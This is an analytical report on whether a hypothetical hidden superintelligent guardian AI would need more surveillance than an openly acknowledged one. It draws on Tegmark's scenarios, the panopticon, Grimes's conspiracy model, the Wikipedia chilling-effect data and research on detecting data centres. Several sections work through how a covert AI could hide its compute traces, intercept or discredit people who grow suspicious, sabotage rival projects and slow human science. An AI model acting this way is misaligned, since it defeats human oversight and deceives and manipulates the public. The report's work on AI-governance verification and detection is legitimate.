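# Does a hidden AI guardian need more surveillance than an open one?

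## Hidden and acknowledged guardians, and how to compare their surveillance

In this report, a guardian is a superintelligent AI (one that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) that protects humanity from catastrophe and can stop people or other AIs from causing one. The catastrophe might be an engineered plague or a rival AI with worse aims. No such system exists, but writers on the future of AI have imagined several, some known to everybody and others to hardly anybody.

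A hidden guardian is one that the public does not know exists. An acknowledged guardian is one whose existence and role are public, even if it keeps some of its methods secret. Most national intelligence services are acknowledged in this sense, since citizens know that the service exists and roughly what it is for, but very little about how it works.

Either guardian would have to watch people, since it cannot stop a plot it has not noticed. Watching to prevent harm is protective surveillance. A hidden guardian also has reason to watch potential discoverers, meaning anyone whose work or position could lead them to find out that it exists. Watching them to keep the guardian secret is concealment surveillance. An acknowledged guardian has no such secret to protect, but its opponents know there is a guardian to oppose. It is unclear which of the two would watch more people, more closely. There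 is no guardian to study, so the evidence has to come from thought experiments and from human institutions that kept secrets or policed openly, which only partly resemble a guardian.

### Three guardians in *Life 3.0*

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve futures that might follow the arrival of advanced AI, three of which contain something like a guardian.

The "benevolent dictator" rules openly. Everybody wears a security bracelet, or has an equivalent implant, through which the AI can watch them in real time and punish, sedate or kill them. Everybody knows that they live under extreme surveillance, and most people think this is a good thing. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. The AI has also divided the Earth into sectors and enforces local rules in each, some of them religious. Crime has practically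 disappeared. Some people would like more say in how their society develops, but they keep quiet because they think challenging the AI would be suicidal.

The "protector god" hides while it monitors all human activities, and it uses what it learns to make small interventions that nobody notices. In Tegmark's example, a protector god watching Germany before the Second World War could have given Hitler a fatal stroke. If the world were drifting into an accidental nuclear war, it could avert the war in a way that people would put down to luck. How well it hides is unclear. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short summary for the Future of Life Institute, repeats the book's wording that "many humans even doubt the AI's existence". People cannot doubt something that nobody has ever suggested to them, so on this wording the protector god is a rumour or an article of faith, and some people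 presumably believe in it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Tegmark has the AI erase people's knowledge that it exists, and only then is it a hidden guardian in the strict sense.

The "gatekeeper" has the much smaller job of preventing the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Tegmark gives it "the least intrusive and disruptive surveillance technology possible" for detecting attempts to build a rival, and a series of escalating responses. It might begin by spreading ideas that make people value self-determination and shun superintelligence. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to wipe their progress from their computers and their memories. The sabotage might go virtually unnoticed, but people would probably know that the gatekeeper existed, since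 Tegmark expects a public controversy over the decision to build one. That makes it an acknowledged guardian with secret methods. It is also only a partial guardian, because it would let humanity go extinct by any route that did not involve a second superintelligence.

Comparing the dictator with the protector god doesn't show how much extra surveillance hiding requires, because the two AIs have different goals. The dictator enforces a whole moral code, including the rules of each religious sector, and that takes a great deal of watching whether or not the AI is hidden. The protector god watches everything so that it can improve human lives in many small ways, which is also a far bigger task than preventing catastrophe. Both therefore watch everyone, while the gatekeeper, with its single narrow aim, may not have to. If these scenarios suggest anything about surveillance, it is that the size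 of the task matters at least as much as secrecy. A fairer match for the protector god is the "Nanny AI" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which Tegmark calls similar except that it doesn't hide, but he doesn't compare how much the two would have to watch. All of these scenarios are also stipulated. Tegmark gave the dictator bracelets, for example, without showing that an openly ruling AI would need them.

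The protector god does show that a guardian can protect its secrecy by means other than surveillance. Tegmark's version lets some preventable suffering happen, because too many rescues would make its existence obvious. It may also hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape detection. In the book's prelude, Tegmark (2017) tells the story of human secret-keepers, the Omega Team, who build a powerful AI called Prometheus inside a company and conceal it from everyone else. The team caps its earnings from one online marketplace at about a million dollars a day, because more would draw attention. It starts its media business with animation, so that nobody asks who the actors are, and it attributes the films to invented suppliers in places that few journalists would bother to visit. Most of this is restraint and cover stories, and very little of it requires the team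 to watch anybody. A hidden guardian could use the same methods to keep people from asking questions, so that it has fewer people to watch.

### An unseen watcher and an unknown one

Hiding can mean two things, and the most famous design for surveillance, the panopticon, involves only one of them. The panopticon is a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in letters he wrote in 1787, which appeared in 1791 as *Panopticon; or, The Inspection-House*. He credited the plan to his brother. The cells run round the circumference and the inspector sits in a lodge at the centre. Each cell has an outer window, so light passes through the cell and lets the inspector see whoever is inside.

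Bentham gives his reasoning in the first letter, reprinted in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 4*. He argues that inspection works better the more constantly people are watched, and that perfect inspection would mean watching every person at every instant. He thought this was impossible, so the next best thing was for each prisoner to believe at every instant that the inspector might be watching, and to have no way to confirm that he wasn't.

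Much of the second letter is about how to keep the prisoner uncertain. Blinds cover the lodge windows to the height of the prisoners' eyes. Light from behind could still show whether anyone was in the lodge, so Bentham divides the room into quarters with partitions, and staggers them because an open door would let the light through again. Thin tin tubes carry voices between the lodge and the cells, so that the inspector doesn't have to shout and no prisoner can tell when he is busy with somebody else.

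All of these devices hide where the inspector is looking, but the lodge itself stands in plain view of every cell. In *Discipline & Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1977) used the tower and its ring of cells as a model of modern power. A study guide from Perlego quotes the principle he drew from Bentham, that power should be "visible and unverifiable". The inmate can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is watching him.

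A hidden guardian cannot deter anyone, because deterrence depends on people believing that someone may catch them, and nobody believes this about a watcher they have never heard of. It therefore has to notice and stop every dangerous attempt itself, including attempts that people would never have begun if they had known about it. A widely rumoured protector god would fall in between, because it would deter only the people who believed the rumour.

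It is harder to say how much less surveillance an acknowledged guardian would need because of deterrence. Bentham relied on deterrence because one inspector cannot look into every cell at once. A superintelligent AI with enough cameras might be able to watch everyone at once, as Tegmark's dictator does, so it may gain little from being able to watch less. Also, unlike prisoners confined to cells, free people who know that a guardian exists can look for places it does not see, and some will not mind getting caught.

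### What "more surveillance" could mean

Before anyone can say which guardian's surveillance would be more pervasive, the word needs breaking up. At least four quantities are in it.

- How many people the guardian watches. A person counts if the guardian has the means to observe them and uses those means at least some of the time, so every prisoner in a panopticon counts, even while the inspector is looking elsewhere.
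- How much of each life it watches. Checking a biologist's orders for laboratory supplies is a small intrusion next to listening to her at dinner.
- For how long. This might be the length of a project, a career or a lifetime.
- How often the watching leads to interference, from a quiet nudge to an arrest or a wiped memory.

A guardian can score high on some of the four measures and low on others. Tegmark's dictator watches everyone, all the time, through a bracelet that nobody takes off, but it may rarely have to punish anyone because almost nobody breaks the rules. The protector god watches just as many people and interferes constantly, in ways too small for them to notice. Someone who cares mostly about privacy will have little reason to prefer one over the other, but someone who cares mostly about being left alone to make decisions might object far more to the protector god.

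Secrecy affects each quantity differently. It may prolong surveillance, because the guardian has to keep its secret indefinitely. An engineer who saw something odd in a data centre thirty years ago could still work out the truth in retirement. Secrecy can both reduce and increase interference, since the protector god withholds some rescues to stay hidden but also adds other interventions, such as slowing down human technology, for the same reason. Counting interventions also treats a nudge and an execution as equal, so the count needs to be read alongside some account of their severity. None of the four quantities measures whether people can watch the guardian in return, which the writer David Brin calls reciprocal transparency.

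### Counting the people

The number of people is the easiest of the four to put into symbols. The comparison here is this reference's own and comes from no published source. It uses these groups:

- P(hidden): everyone a hidden guardian must watch in order to prevent catastrophe.
- P(open): everyone an acknowledged guardian must watch for that same purpose.
- C: everyone a hidden guardian must watch in order to keep its secret.
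- R: everyone an acknowledged guardian must watch because they may resist or evade it.

A hidden guardian watches everyone who is in P(hidden) or C. An acknowledged guardian watches everyone who is in P(open) or R. Hiding therefore costs more when

|P(hidden) ∪ C| > |P(open) ∪ R|

Here the bars mean "the number of people in", and ∪ merges two groups while counting anyone who belongs to both only once. That last detail does a lot of work. A virologist might be able to make a plague, and she might also be well placed to notice that other people's plagues keep mysteriously failing. A guardian that already watches her as a possible plague-maker adds nobody to its list by watching her as a possible discoverer. In general

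|P(hidden) ∪ C| = |P(hidden)| + |C| − |P(hidden) ∩ C|

where ∩ picks out the people who belong to both groups. If the two guardians need exactly the same protective surveillance, P(hidden) and P(open) are a single group P, which cancels from the two sides. What remains is whether more people outside P are potential discoverers or potential resisters.

Hidden and open guardians might not need the same amount of protective surveillance. Deterrence could reduce P(open) if it put whole groups of people off dangerous work so thoroughly that the guardian could stop checking on them. P(hidden) could also be smaller because of secrecy, since people who don't suspect they are being watched won't hide their dangerous work from a few well-placed sensors.

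The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that only specialists can cause the catastrophe, and that P is 2 million people for either guardian. Suppose also that there are 5 million potential discoverers, of whom 1 million are already in P, and 3 million potential resisters, of whom 1.5 million are already in P. The hidden guardian then watches 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 million people and the acknowledged guardian watches 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 million, so hiding requires watching 2.5 million more people. The table compares this case with two variations, also invented.

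| Invented case | P | C outside P | R outside P | Hidden guardian watches | Acknowledged guardian watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist danger, little resistance | 2 million | 4 million | 1.5 million | 6 million | 3.5 million |
| Specialist danger, wide resistance | 2 million | 4 million | 38.5 million | 6 million | 40.5 million |
| A danger that anyone could cause | 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |

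In the middle row, open rule by a machine provokes 40 million people instead of 3 million, and the answer reverses. With the other numbers unchanged, it reverses once R outside P passes 4 million. In the bottom row, the danger alone puts everyone under watch, much as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", a 2019 thought experiment in which everyone wears a monitored camera and microphone. Neither secrecy nor resistance can then add anyone to the list, so the guardians can differ only in how deeply they watch, how long they watch, or how often they step in.

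A guardian that watches more people can still do less surveillance in total if it watches each person less. In the top row, the hidden guardian watches 6 million people and the acknowledged one watches 3.5 million. The hidden guardian might need an average of one hour of observation per person per day, because most potential discoverers need only a light check, while the acknowledged guardian might need three, because resisters take precautions. The hidden guardian would then carry out 6 million hours of observation a day and the acknowledged one 10.5 million.

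There are no real figures to put in place of these. A guardian would also have no ready list of the people in C or R. It would have to work out who might discover its existence or turn against it, and it could hardly do so without looking at many people who belong to neither group. If that first look counts as watching, both totals rise, possibly by a lot, and the increase is larger for the guardian whose group is harder to identify.

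## The case that hiding requires more surveillance

The argument that a hidden guardian would need more surveillance has eight steps. It rests on who could discover the guardian and how few of them it could miss and still stay hidden.

1. A guardian needs computers to run on, and it has to intervene in the world to stop catastrophes.
2. Both the computers and the interventions leave traces.
3. Some people are well placed to notice those traces and work out what caused them.
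4. If one of these people shares convincing evidence, the secret is out, and the guardian probably cannot get it back.
5. The guardian therefore has to catch suspicions before anybody shares them, for as long as it means to stay hidden.
6. It cannot tell in advance who will become suspicious, so it has to watch nearly everyone who might.
7. Many of these people could never cause a catastrophe, so the guardian would otherwise have no reason to watch them.
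8. An acknowledged guardian has no such secret and can leave them alone.

It follows that the hidden guardian watches more people, unless openness creates an equally large group of resisters.

### The traces and who could notice them

| Trace | What would look odd | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Advanced chips with no known owner, or a huge cooling plant on an anonymous building | Chip engineers, data-centre suppliers, intelligence agencies with satellites |
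| Electricity | A heavy load that stays level day and night and belongs to no known customer | Grid engineers |
| Network traffic | Data leaving machines that should be idle | Security researchers, network operators |
| Failing rivals | Well-funded AI projects that keep breaking down | Rival AI builders, intelligence agencies |
| Runs of luck | Fewer disasters than the known risks would predict | Statisticians, insurers |

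The physical traces are the best understood, because several proposed treaties on AI would need someone to find secret data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. The site also needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and proposes surveillance of power grids and off-grid generators to find such sites.

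Outsiders with no special access can already do some of this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a site's capacity by comparing satellite images of its cooling equipment with permits and hardware specifications, as described in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the group has also matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, still have no known owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the records of companies supplying other specialised parts could help reveal a hidden site. A guardian could avoid these checks by using other people's machines, but it would then leave unexplained software and network traffic, which security researchers look for every day.

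*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that governments look for covert AI projects through intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and paid whistleblowers, perhaps with asylum for a whistleblower's family. Investigators enforcing a treaty this way would be looking for human cheats, but they could find a hidden guardian by accident, so it would have to watch out for them. Scher also reports estimates of how many researchers matter to frontier AI, ranging from thousands (only technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer), and considers tens of thousands reasonable. Nobody has made a similar count of the people who might accidentally discover a guardian.

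A run of good luck is harder to interpret than electricity use. Suppose experts expect a certain kind of major accident once a decade on average, and fifty years pass without one. If the experts are right and the accidents are independent, the chance of that is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. A statistician would find this interesting, but she would first suspect that the experts had overestimated the danger, and she would usually be right. The lack of accidents might point to a guardian only when combined with another trace, such as an unexplained building full of chips.

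### Catching suspicion before it spreads

Suppose a grid engineer notices a steady 10-megawatt load that no customer is paying for. While only she knows, the guardian might persuade her that a meter is faulty. Once she has emailed five colleagues, it has six people to deal with, and any of them can check the meter. If each colleague tells five more, it has 31. Some will have kept copies of the readings, and the story about the meter is unlikely to satisfy them all.

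To step in early enough, the guardian has to read her email before it arrives, which means reading the email of everyone who might send one like it. Even that is too late if she first mentions the load to a colleague over lunch. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom's 2003 argument that people may be living in a simulation run by a more advanced civilisation, suggests an extreme version of early interception. The simulation's director could keep track of the beliefs in every human brain and, if any brain noticed an anomaly, edit it before the simulation was spoiled. The director would already have this information because its computer runs the brains, but a guardian in the physical world would have to collect it, which would be far more intrusive than reading email.

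Concealment can also leave new traces. If the guardian deletes the engineer's readings, the grid's records may no longer match the copy in the billing department. If it distracts a statistician from a promising question, her co-author may wonder why she dropped it. Even missing information can be a clue, as it was for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov when American research on nuclear fission disappeared from the journals.

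How much this matters depends on how many new suspicions each cover-up sets off. Call the average r, and suppose that the guardian begins with 10 suspicions a year. Covering those up produces 10r more, covering up the new ones produces 10r², and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

10 + 10r + 10r² + ... = 10/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the guardian has 20 suspicions to catch instead of 10, and at r = 0.9 it has 100. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit, and the guardian has to keep widening its surveillance to protect its earlier cover-ups, as some human security services have done. A superintelligent AI would presumably choose cover-ups that kept r low, but to do so it would need to know a good deal about the people it had to convince.

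Isaac Asimov's novel *Second Foundation* (1953) is an early fictional treatment of the problem. Its hidden guardians are a secret society of psychologists who alter minds to keep the history of the galaxy on a planned course. Scientists find signs of tampering in the minds of several leading figures and set out to hunt the society down. The society escapes by feeding them false evidence, sacrificing some of its agents so that the scientists mistake them for the whole organisation. British intelligence also fed false evidence to Germany in the Second World War.

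### How many exposures the guardian can miss

All the inputs in this calculation are assumptions. Suppose there are a million potential discoverers (N), and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year (q) of finding out about the guardian and saying so, if nothing stops them. The expected number of exposures per year is

Nq = 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10

If the guardian intercepts a fraction f of these, and the exposures are independent of one another, the risk that at least one gets through in T years is

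1 − e^(−NqT(1 − f))

To hold the risk to 1% in a single year, the guardian can let through an average of only about 0.01 exposures, so it can miss only about one in 1,000 potential exposures (an interception rate of about 99.9%). A risk of 1% a year still adds up to about 40% over 50 years. To hold the risk to 1% for the whole 50 years, the guardian can miss only about one in 50,000 (an interception rate of about 99.998%).

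These are percentages of exposures, but they also affect how many people the guardian has to watch, because it cannot intercept anyone it isn't watching. Suppose all the potential discoverers are equally likely to find out and the guardian leaves 1% of them unwatched. Those 10,000 people produce an average of 0.1 exposures a year, so the yearly risk is almost 10% even if the guardian intercepts every other exposure. It could watch far fewer people if it knew that nearly all the risk came from a small group, such as the engineers at a few sites.

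The guardian would also interfere with people who had discovered nothing. If each year it mistook an innocent question for real suspicion in only one of every thousand potential discoverers, it would have 1,000 false alarms alongside the 10 real cases. It might well act on most of them, because a needless nudge would do it little harm and missing a real case could end its secrecy.

### Grimes's model of how long conspiracies last

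There is little evidence to put in place of the invented 1 in 100,000. The best-known attempt to measure something similar is by the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that large conspiracies would soon fall apart. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal *PLOS ONE*, assumes that any member of a conspiracy might leak the secret, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If the number of members stays at N, the chance that the conspiracy has failed after t years is

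L(t) = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here p is the chance that a given member leaks the secret in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of failure.

He estimated p from three real cases, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People (Grimes's maximum) | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
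|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate to favor the conspirators. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. For the chance of exposure to stay below 5% over 50 years, a conspiracy could have no more than 251 members.

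In the paper, Grimes miscalculated the chance of failure for conspiracies whose membership shrank as conspirators died. He multiplied the failure rate at the end of the period by the length of the whole period. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this made the total chance of failure rise and then fall, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral, which adds up the rate as it changes, and the corrected curves only rise. His main results assumed a constant membership, so they stayed the same.

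The estimates of p are a more serious problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that they rest on only three cases and on guesses about how many people were involved. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens worked on the programme. He chose high numbers deliberately, because they make p smaller. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that all three conspiracies came to light, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so p could be too high.

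For very large groups, the answer also depends on the unit of time, because the failure rate in the formula cannot exceed one per unit, however many people know the secret. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used almost the same p but counted in weeks, and found that a secret kept by 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. For the same number of people, the yearly formula gives about three years. Counting expected exposures directly, as in the interception example, avoids this problem.

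A more basic difficulty is that Grimes models insiders who leak a secret and leaves out outsiders who work it out for themselves. A hidden guardian may have no human insiders at all, and the grid engineer is dangerous to it because of what she can infer.

The three cases may be closer to her situation than Grimes intended. Hagen reports an argument by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst each came across, at work, something other people were doing. Hagen replies that all three were at least inside the institutions concerned. On that reading, p is roughly the chance that an employee discovers the institution's secret and tells the world. If a million potential discoverers had Grimes's lowest rate, the guardian would face about 4 exposures a year and have to intercept 99.75% of them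 to keep the yearly risk to 1%. At his highest rate, it would face 245 and have to intercept 99.996%. But the staff of an intelligence agency are much closer to its secrets than a grid engineer is to a guardian's, so the rate for true outsiders could be far below both.

### A guardian that leaves almost no trace

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that many people could notice something. Koopmanschap and Barten found that outsiders could detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that detection became much harder below that size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like the chillers on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features. They cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts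 but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher calls clusters of fewer than eight H100s "effectively undetectable".

Nobody knows how much computing power a guardian would need. If it could run on a few dozen chips, or on small amounts of spare capacity in ordinary data centres, most chip and grid engineers would have nothing to find. But surveillance also takes computing power. A guardian that monitors a million potential discoverers has to move and process much more data than one that monitors a thousand, so watching more people also gives them more to notice.

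The guardian's interventions might also be hard to recognise, even though a small computer would not hide them. AI projects fail for many ordinary reasons, and a few acts of sabotage could be mistaken for ordinary failures. Rival AI builders are the people most likely to suspect sabotage, and a guardian that wants to prevent dangerous AI has to watch them anyway.

If each potential discoverer still has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of making the discovery, the amount of interception depends heavily on how many of them there are.

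| Potential discoverers | Expected exposures per year | Interception needed for 1% risk in one year | Interception needed for 1% risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | None | 98% |
| 20 | 0.0002 | None | None |

With 20 potential discoverers, the guardian could leave all of them alone for 50 years and still face only a 1% risk. In that case, hiding would require almost no extra surveillance.

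Some exposures might not matter much either. Hagen notes that leaks and confessions often fail to turn a conspiracy theory into an accepted fact, and that a secret can survive if most of the people who matter don't believe the rumours. A guardian could perhaps let a statistician publish her strange run of luck and trust her colleagues to explain it away. It would have more trouble with an engineer who could give people an address to check.

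The guardian would have to know how many potential discoverers it had before it could safely stop watching them. If it believed it had 20 when it really had 10,000, and so left them all alone, the chance that one of them would expose it within 50 years would be more than 99%.

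## The case that open rule requires as much or more

An acknowledged guardian can ignore the grid engineer who notices its electricity use, because it has no secret for her to expose. But everyone who dislikes it or is planning something it would stop also knows it exists. Some will change their habits to evade it, and others may try to break it or shut it down. If dealing with them takes enough extra surveillance, open rule could require as much as hiding does, or more.

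### Evasion and resistance

Suppose a small group wants to release an engineered plague. If its members have never heard of a guardian, they worry mainly about the police. They might order supplies through an ordinary laboratory account and discuss the plan by phone, and a hidden guardian could find them by watching either. Once they know that a superintelligent AI is looking for people like them, they will meet outdoors, pay through intermediaries and keep their notes on paper.

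Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching any one channel, such as phone calls or purchases, exposes unsuspecting plotters 90% of the time and careful plotters only 30% of the time. If the channels are independent, a guardian that watches n of them misses unsuspecting plotters with probability 0.1ⁿ and careful ones with probability 0.7ⁿ. To reduce the chance of missing them to at most 1%, a hidden guardian facing unsuspecting plotters has to watch 2 channels, while an open guardian facing careful ones has to watch 13. Even 13 may be too few, because people who are careful on the phone tend to be careful about everything else. Neither guardian knows in advance who the plotters are, so it has to watch those channels for everyone who might be one. Evasion may therefore greatly increase how much the guardian sees of each person's life, without increasing the number of people it watches.

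Innocent people evade surveillance too. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* mentions surveys that found sharply increased use of privacy-protecting browsers and messaging tools. When millions of people use such tools because they dislike being watched, a guardian can no longer pick out plotters by their use of them.

It is harder to judge how much surveillance resistance would require. An acknowledged guardian may have to protect its data centres, power lines and suppliers, and it may want to know who is organising against it. But it only needs to watch its opponents if they could do it serious harm. An AI as secure as Tegmark's benevolent dictator could let its critics complain without watching them. A newly built guardian that runs at a few known sites would have more reason to watch them, because it would be easier to attack.

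### What Wikipedia readers did after June 2013

The nearest evidence on how people behave under known surveillance comes from June 2013, when the press began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then read less about terrorism on the English Wikipedia. Penney studied 48 articles, from "Dirty bomb" to "Nigeria", that matched the terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The study used the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all.

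The method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before June 2013, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here β₂ is the sudden jump or drop and β₃ is the change in slope. In a simple comparison of averages, a long decline in traffic could look like a reaction to Snowden. This method is meant to separate the two.

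| Articles | Sudden fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| 47 on terrorism, leaving out "Hamas" | Just under 25% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| 30 on terrorism, on the most privacy-sensitive topics | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |

Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza sharply increased its views in two of the months. Without that article, the trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

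The part of the fall that surveillance explains is probably well below 30%. Subtracting the 15% fall across all of Wikipedia leaves about 10 percentage points. Comparing it with domestic security articles, which cover subjects such as the border patrol, leaves only 7. When Penney corrected for autocorrelation (the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last), the two falls became 25% and 7%, a difference of 18 points. Penney also writes that the original 19% fall was not statistically significant, but the study's table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

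The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful method but points out that the data on the terrorism articles cover only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so they are a poor check on the long decline in views of those articles. The move to phones is less likely to explain a sudden drop in a single month.

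Other measures suggest a modest effect. Penney reports that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Penney also asked 415 people to rate how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), below the midpoint of 3.

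The argument continued in court, where the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, was suing the NSA and relied on a later analysis by Penney. Salzberg reviewed that analysis for the US Department of Justice (*Salzberg Declaration*), and Penney called the review flawed (*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, 2019). Salzberg objected that the comparison articles were unsuitable controls, that data ending in July 2014 could not show an effect years later, and that nothing tied the fall to the NSA programme in dispute (*Second Salzberg Declaration*, 2019). The last objection matters less for a guardian, because people who believe they are being watched may change their behaviour whichever programme they have in mind.

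These results could mean that an acknowledged guardian needs either less surveillance or more. Some people seem to change even legal behavior when they learn about surveillance, but about three-quarters of the views continued, so most reading stayed where a watcher could see it. Penney counted views, not people, so nobody can tell whether the missing readers were curious students or would-be bombers. If they were students, the guardian has fewer innocent people to rule out, but if they were bombers who found another source, it can no longer see the people it most needs to watch. Readers also learned in 2013 that a government had been watching in secret, and they might react differently to a guardian that had announced itself from the start.

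### Goertzel's AI Nanny

At least one detailed proposal for an acknowledged guardian includes very heavy surveillance. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, explores an AI with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would delay the singularity, meaning the runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understood how to make it go well, or else prevent it forever. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an earlier magazine article, lists the features that such a system would have:

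- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world
- control of a huge number of robots, and connections to home automation, robot factories and self-driving cars
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose the actions it calculates will best achieve them
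- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or quickly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other work
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
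- a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who think it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel prefers an open, international and democratic process for building the AI nanny, though he thinks one party could install it without asking everyone else. Either way, it would run the world's robots for two centuries, so people would presumably know it was there.

An open guardian can still watch people closely, as Goertzel's nanny does. Goertzel wants the surveillance because he expects technology to let small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, not because the nanny is open. He gives the example of a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people who join forces with terrorists. A hidden nanny with the same job would need the same surveillance. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a later variation on the idea, goes further and describes an "AI police" that would serve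 as the operating system on most computers and watch the world through them.

Goertzel's proposal gives some support to the resistance argument. He considers whether the nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them, and replies that anyone who suspected this might capture the developers and torture them for the password. An openly built guardian might therefore have to protect its makers and watch the people around them.

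The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that a nanny AI is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody may build a more intelligent ordinary AI before the nanny is ready. He thinks enormous international co-ordination might prevent this, but that a single breakaway project could ruin it. If he is right, governments that openly set out to build a guardian would have to watch every serious AI project in the world before they had a guardian to help them, and their announcement would give rivals a reason to hurry. A secret project would not give rivals that warning, but it could hardly organise a worldwide system for holding them back.

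### Could a hidden guardian get by with very little?

The case against hiding assumes that many people could discover the guardian and that it must make a special effort to watch them. A superintelligent AI might be able to avoid this.

A hidden guardian might find everything it needs in data that already exist. It might use people's emails, purchases, phone locations and laboratory orders to work out who is planning an attack and who has begun to suspect that there is a guardian, without any new cameras or microphones. This assumes that it can infer people's intentions from such records with very few mistakes. If 800 of the world's 8 billion people were planning a catastrophe, a guardian that wrongly suspected one innocent person in 1,000 would have about 8 million innocent suspects. To have no more innocent suspects than real ones, it would need an error rate of one in 10 million. A guardian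 that could infer intentions only fairly well would have to look more closely at millions of people, and the existing data would no longer be enough.

A hidden guardian with perfect inference would still be watching everyone, since it would be reading everyone's records, but hiding would add little to the total surveillance. An open guardian could read the same records, so hiding helps only if people make their records less reliable when they know who is reading them. The Wikipedia results suggest that many people would carry on much as before, though a few determined plotters could matter more than everyone else.

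A superintelligence might also hide so well that almost nobody could discover it. To do this, it has to understand every trace it leaves better than any human investigator does, and stay ahead as science improves. A small lead might be enough at first, but the number of potential discoverers could grow. The guardian in the earlier example had 20 potential discoverers and faced a risk of about 1% over 50 years. If better instruments and records double that number every five years, it reaches about 20,000 by the end, and the risk over the whole period rises to about 77%. The guardian could slow down human science instead of watching the scientists, as Tegmark's protector god may do, but that would replace surveillance with interference.

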